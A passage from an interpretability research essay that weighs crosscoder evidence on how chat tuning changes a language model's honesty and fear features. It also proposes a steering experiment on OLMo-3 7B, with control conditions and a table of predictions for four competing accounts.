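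These features also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues added sets of features to the base model's hidden states, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the chat model's. They ranked 3,176 features from the second crosscoder by Δ. Near the start of a reply, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. But over full replies, the crosscoder missed at least as much of the difference as it captured.

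Even the features that passed may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that tuning created from an old one that now responds to different text. The crosscoder assigns each feature a single strength for both models. If the base model had a direction for fear, and tuning made that direction respond to questions about the model's own fears, the crosscoder might represent the change as a separate chat-only feature.

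The examples also don't include a general feature for sincerity or fear. The features mostly detect situations in which an assistant should reply in a particular way, such as by correcting a user or explaining that it has no feelings. Tuning may have created these detectors without changing the underlying concepts.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

OLMo-3 7B would be a good model for testing the four accounts, because every stage of its tuning is public and vectors from one stage can be used in another without a map.

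To avoid relying on instructions, researchers could extract the vectors from stories. For honesty, the stories should vary sincerity and truth separately:

| | The character says what she believes | The character says the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief is true | Sincere and true | Lie and false |
| Her belief is false | Sincere and false | Lie that happens to be true |

Subtracting the average for the lies from the average for the sincere statements would cancel the effect of truth. For fear, each pair of stories could describe the same event, with a frightened character in one story and a calm character in the other. The fear should show in what the character does, and the two sets of stories should use similar words.

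All the models would read the same stories, so a base model's failure to produce suitable text could not explain a weaker vector. Researchers should extract each vector twice, once from each half of the stories. The cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors shows how much disagreement to expect from noise alone, and only a lower similarity between models would suggest that the direction had changed.

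They would then steer every model with every vector at several positive and negative strengths, scaled to the length of the steered model's hidden states. All the models should continue the same stories, and then answer users after the same example conversations. A story could test honesty by having a character state a belief and later giving them a reason to deny it. To test fear, a judge could rate what a character does next.

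The controls would be random vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled stories, vectors from OLMo-3's untrained checkpoint and a vector for an unrelated trait, such as formality. None of these should have much effect on honesty or fear.

For each model, a graph of the trait score against steering strength gives two numbers. The slope estimates the gain, and the score without steering shows how strongly the model expresses the trait by default. The accounts predict different results:

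| Account | Slope in the tuned model | Base vector in the tuned model | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Steeper than in the base model | As good as the tuned model's own | Example conversations don't make the base model's slope as steep |
| Selection | About the same, with a higher score before steering | As good as the tuned model's own | Examples of the right character raise the base model's score to the tuned model's, and that character's other traits appear too |
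| Reorientation | About the same when each model uses its own vector | Weaker, roughly in line with the cosine similarity | The vectors differ more between models than between halves of the stories |
| Creation | Above zero, while no vector works in the base model | No effect | Removing the new features from the tuned model restores the base model's behaviour |

Steering towards dishonesty would be an especially good way to tell amplification from selection. In the small model introduced at the start, a push of −2 gives an output of −1 in the base model, −3 in a tuned model with a higher gain, and +1 in one with a higher offset. So if tuning amplified honesty, the tuned model should lie more readily than the base model when steered hard towards lying, whereas if tuning selected an honest speaker, it should lie less readily at every strength. The scores need room to move in both directions,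 because a model that almost never lies would score about the same at every strength under any account.

For emotion, the comparison should cover cheerful and gloomy characters as well as frightened ones. Amplification would make the tuned model respond more strongly than the base model to the vectors for all three emotions. If tuning had instead selected a subdued speaker, the model would be less cheerful and more gloomy before any steering, but its response to each vector would be as strong as before. If tuning had rotated the fear direction, the base model's fear vector might produce a mixture of fear and some other emotion in the tuned model. If tuning had only created a feature for questions about the model's own feelings, removing that feature would change the answer to "When were you scared?" but not how the model writes a frightened character.

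Different stages of tuning may have different effects. SFT might select a speaker, and DPO might then reduce the gain on some of its traits. Comparing only the base and final models would then show both effects combined. Repeating the measurements after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning would separate them.
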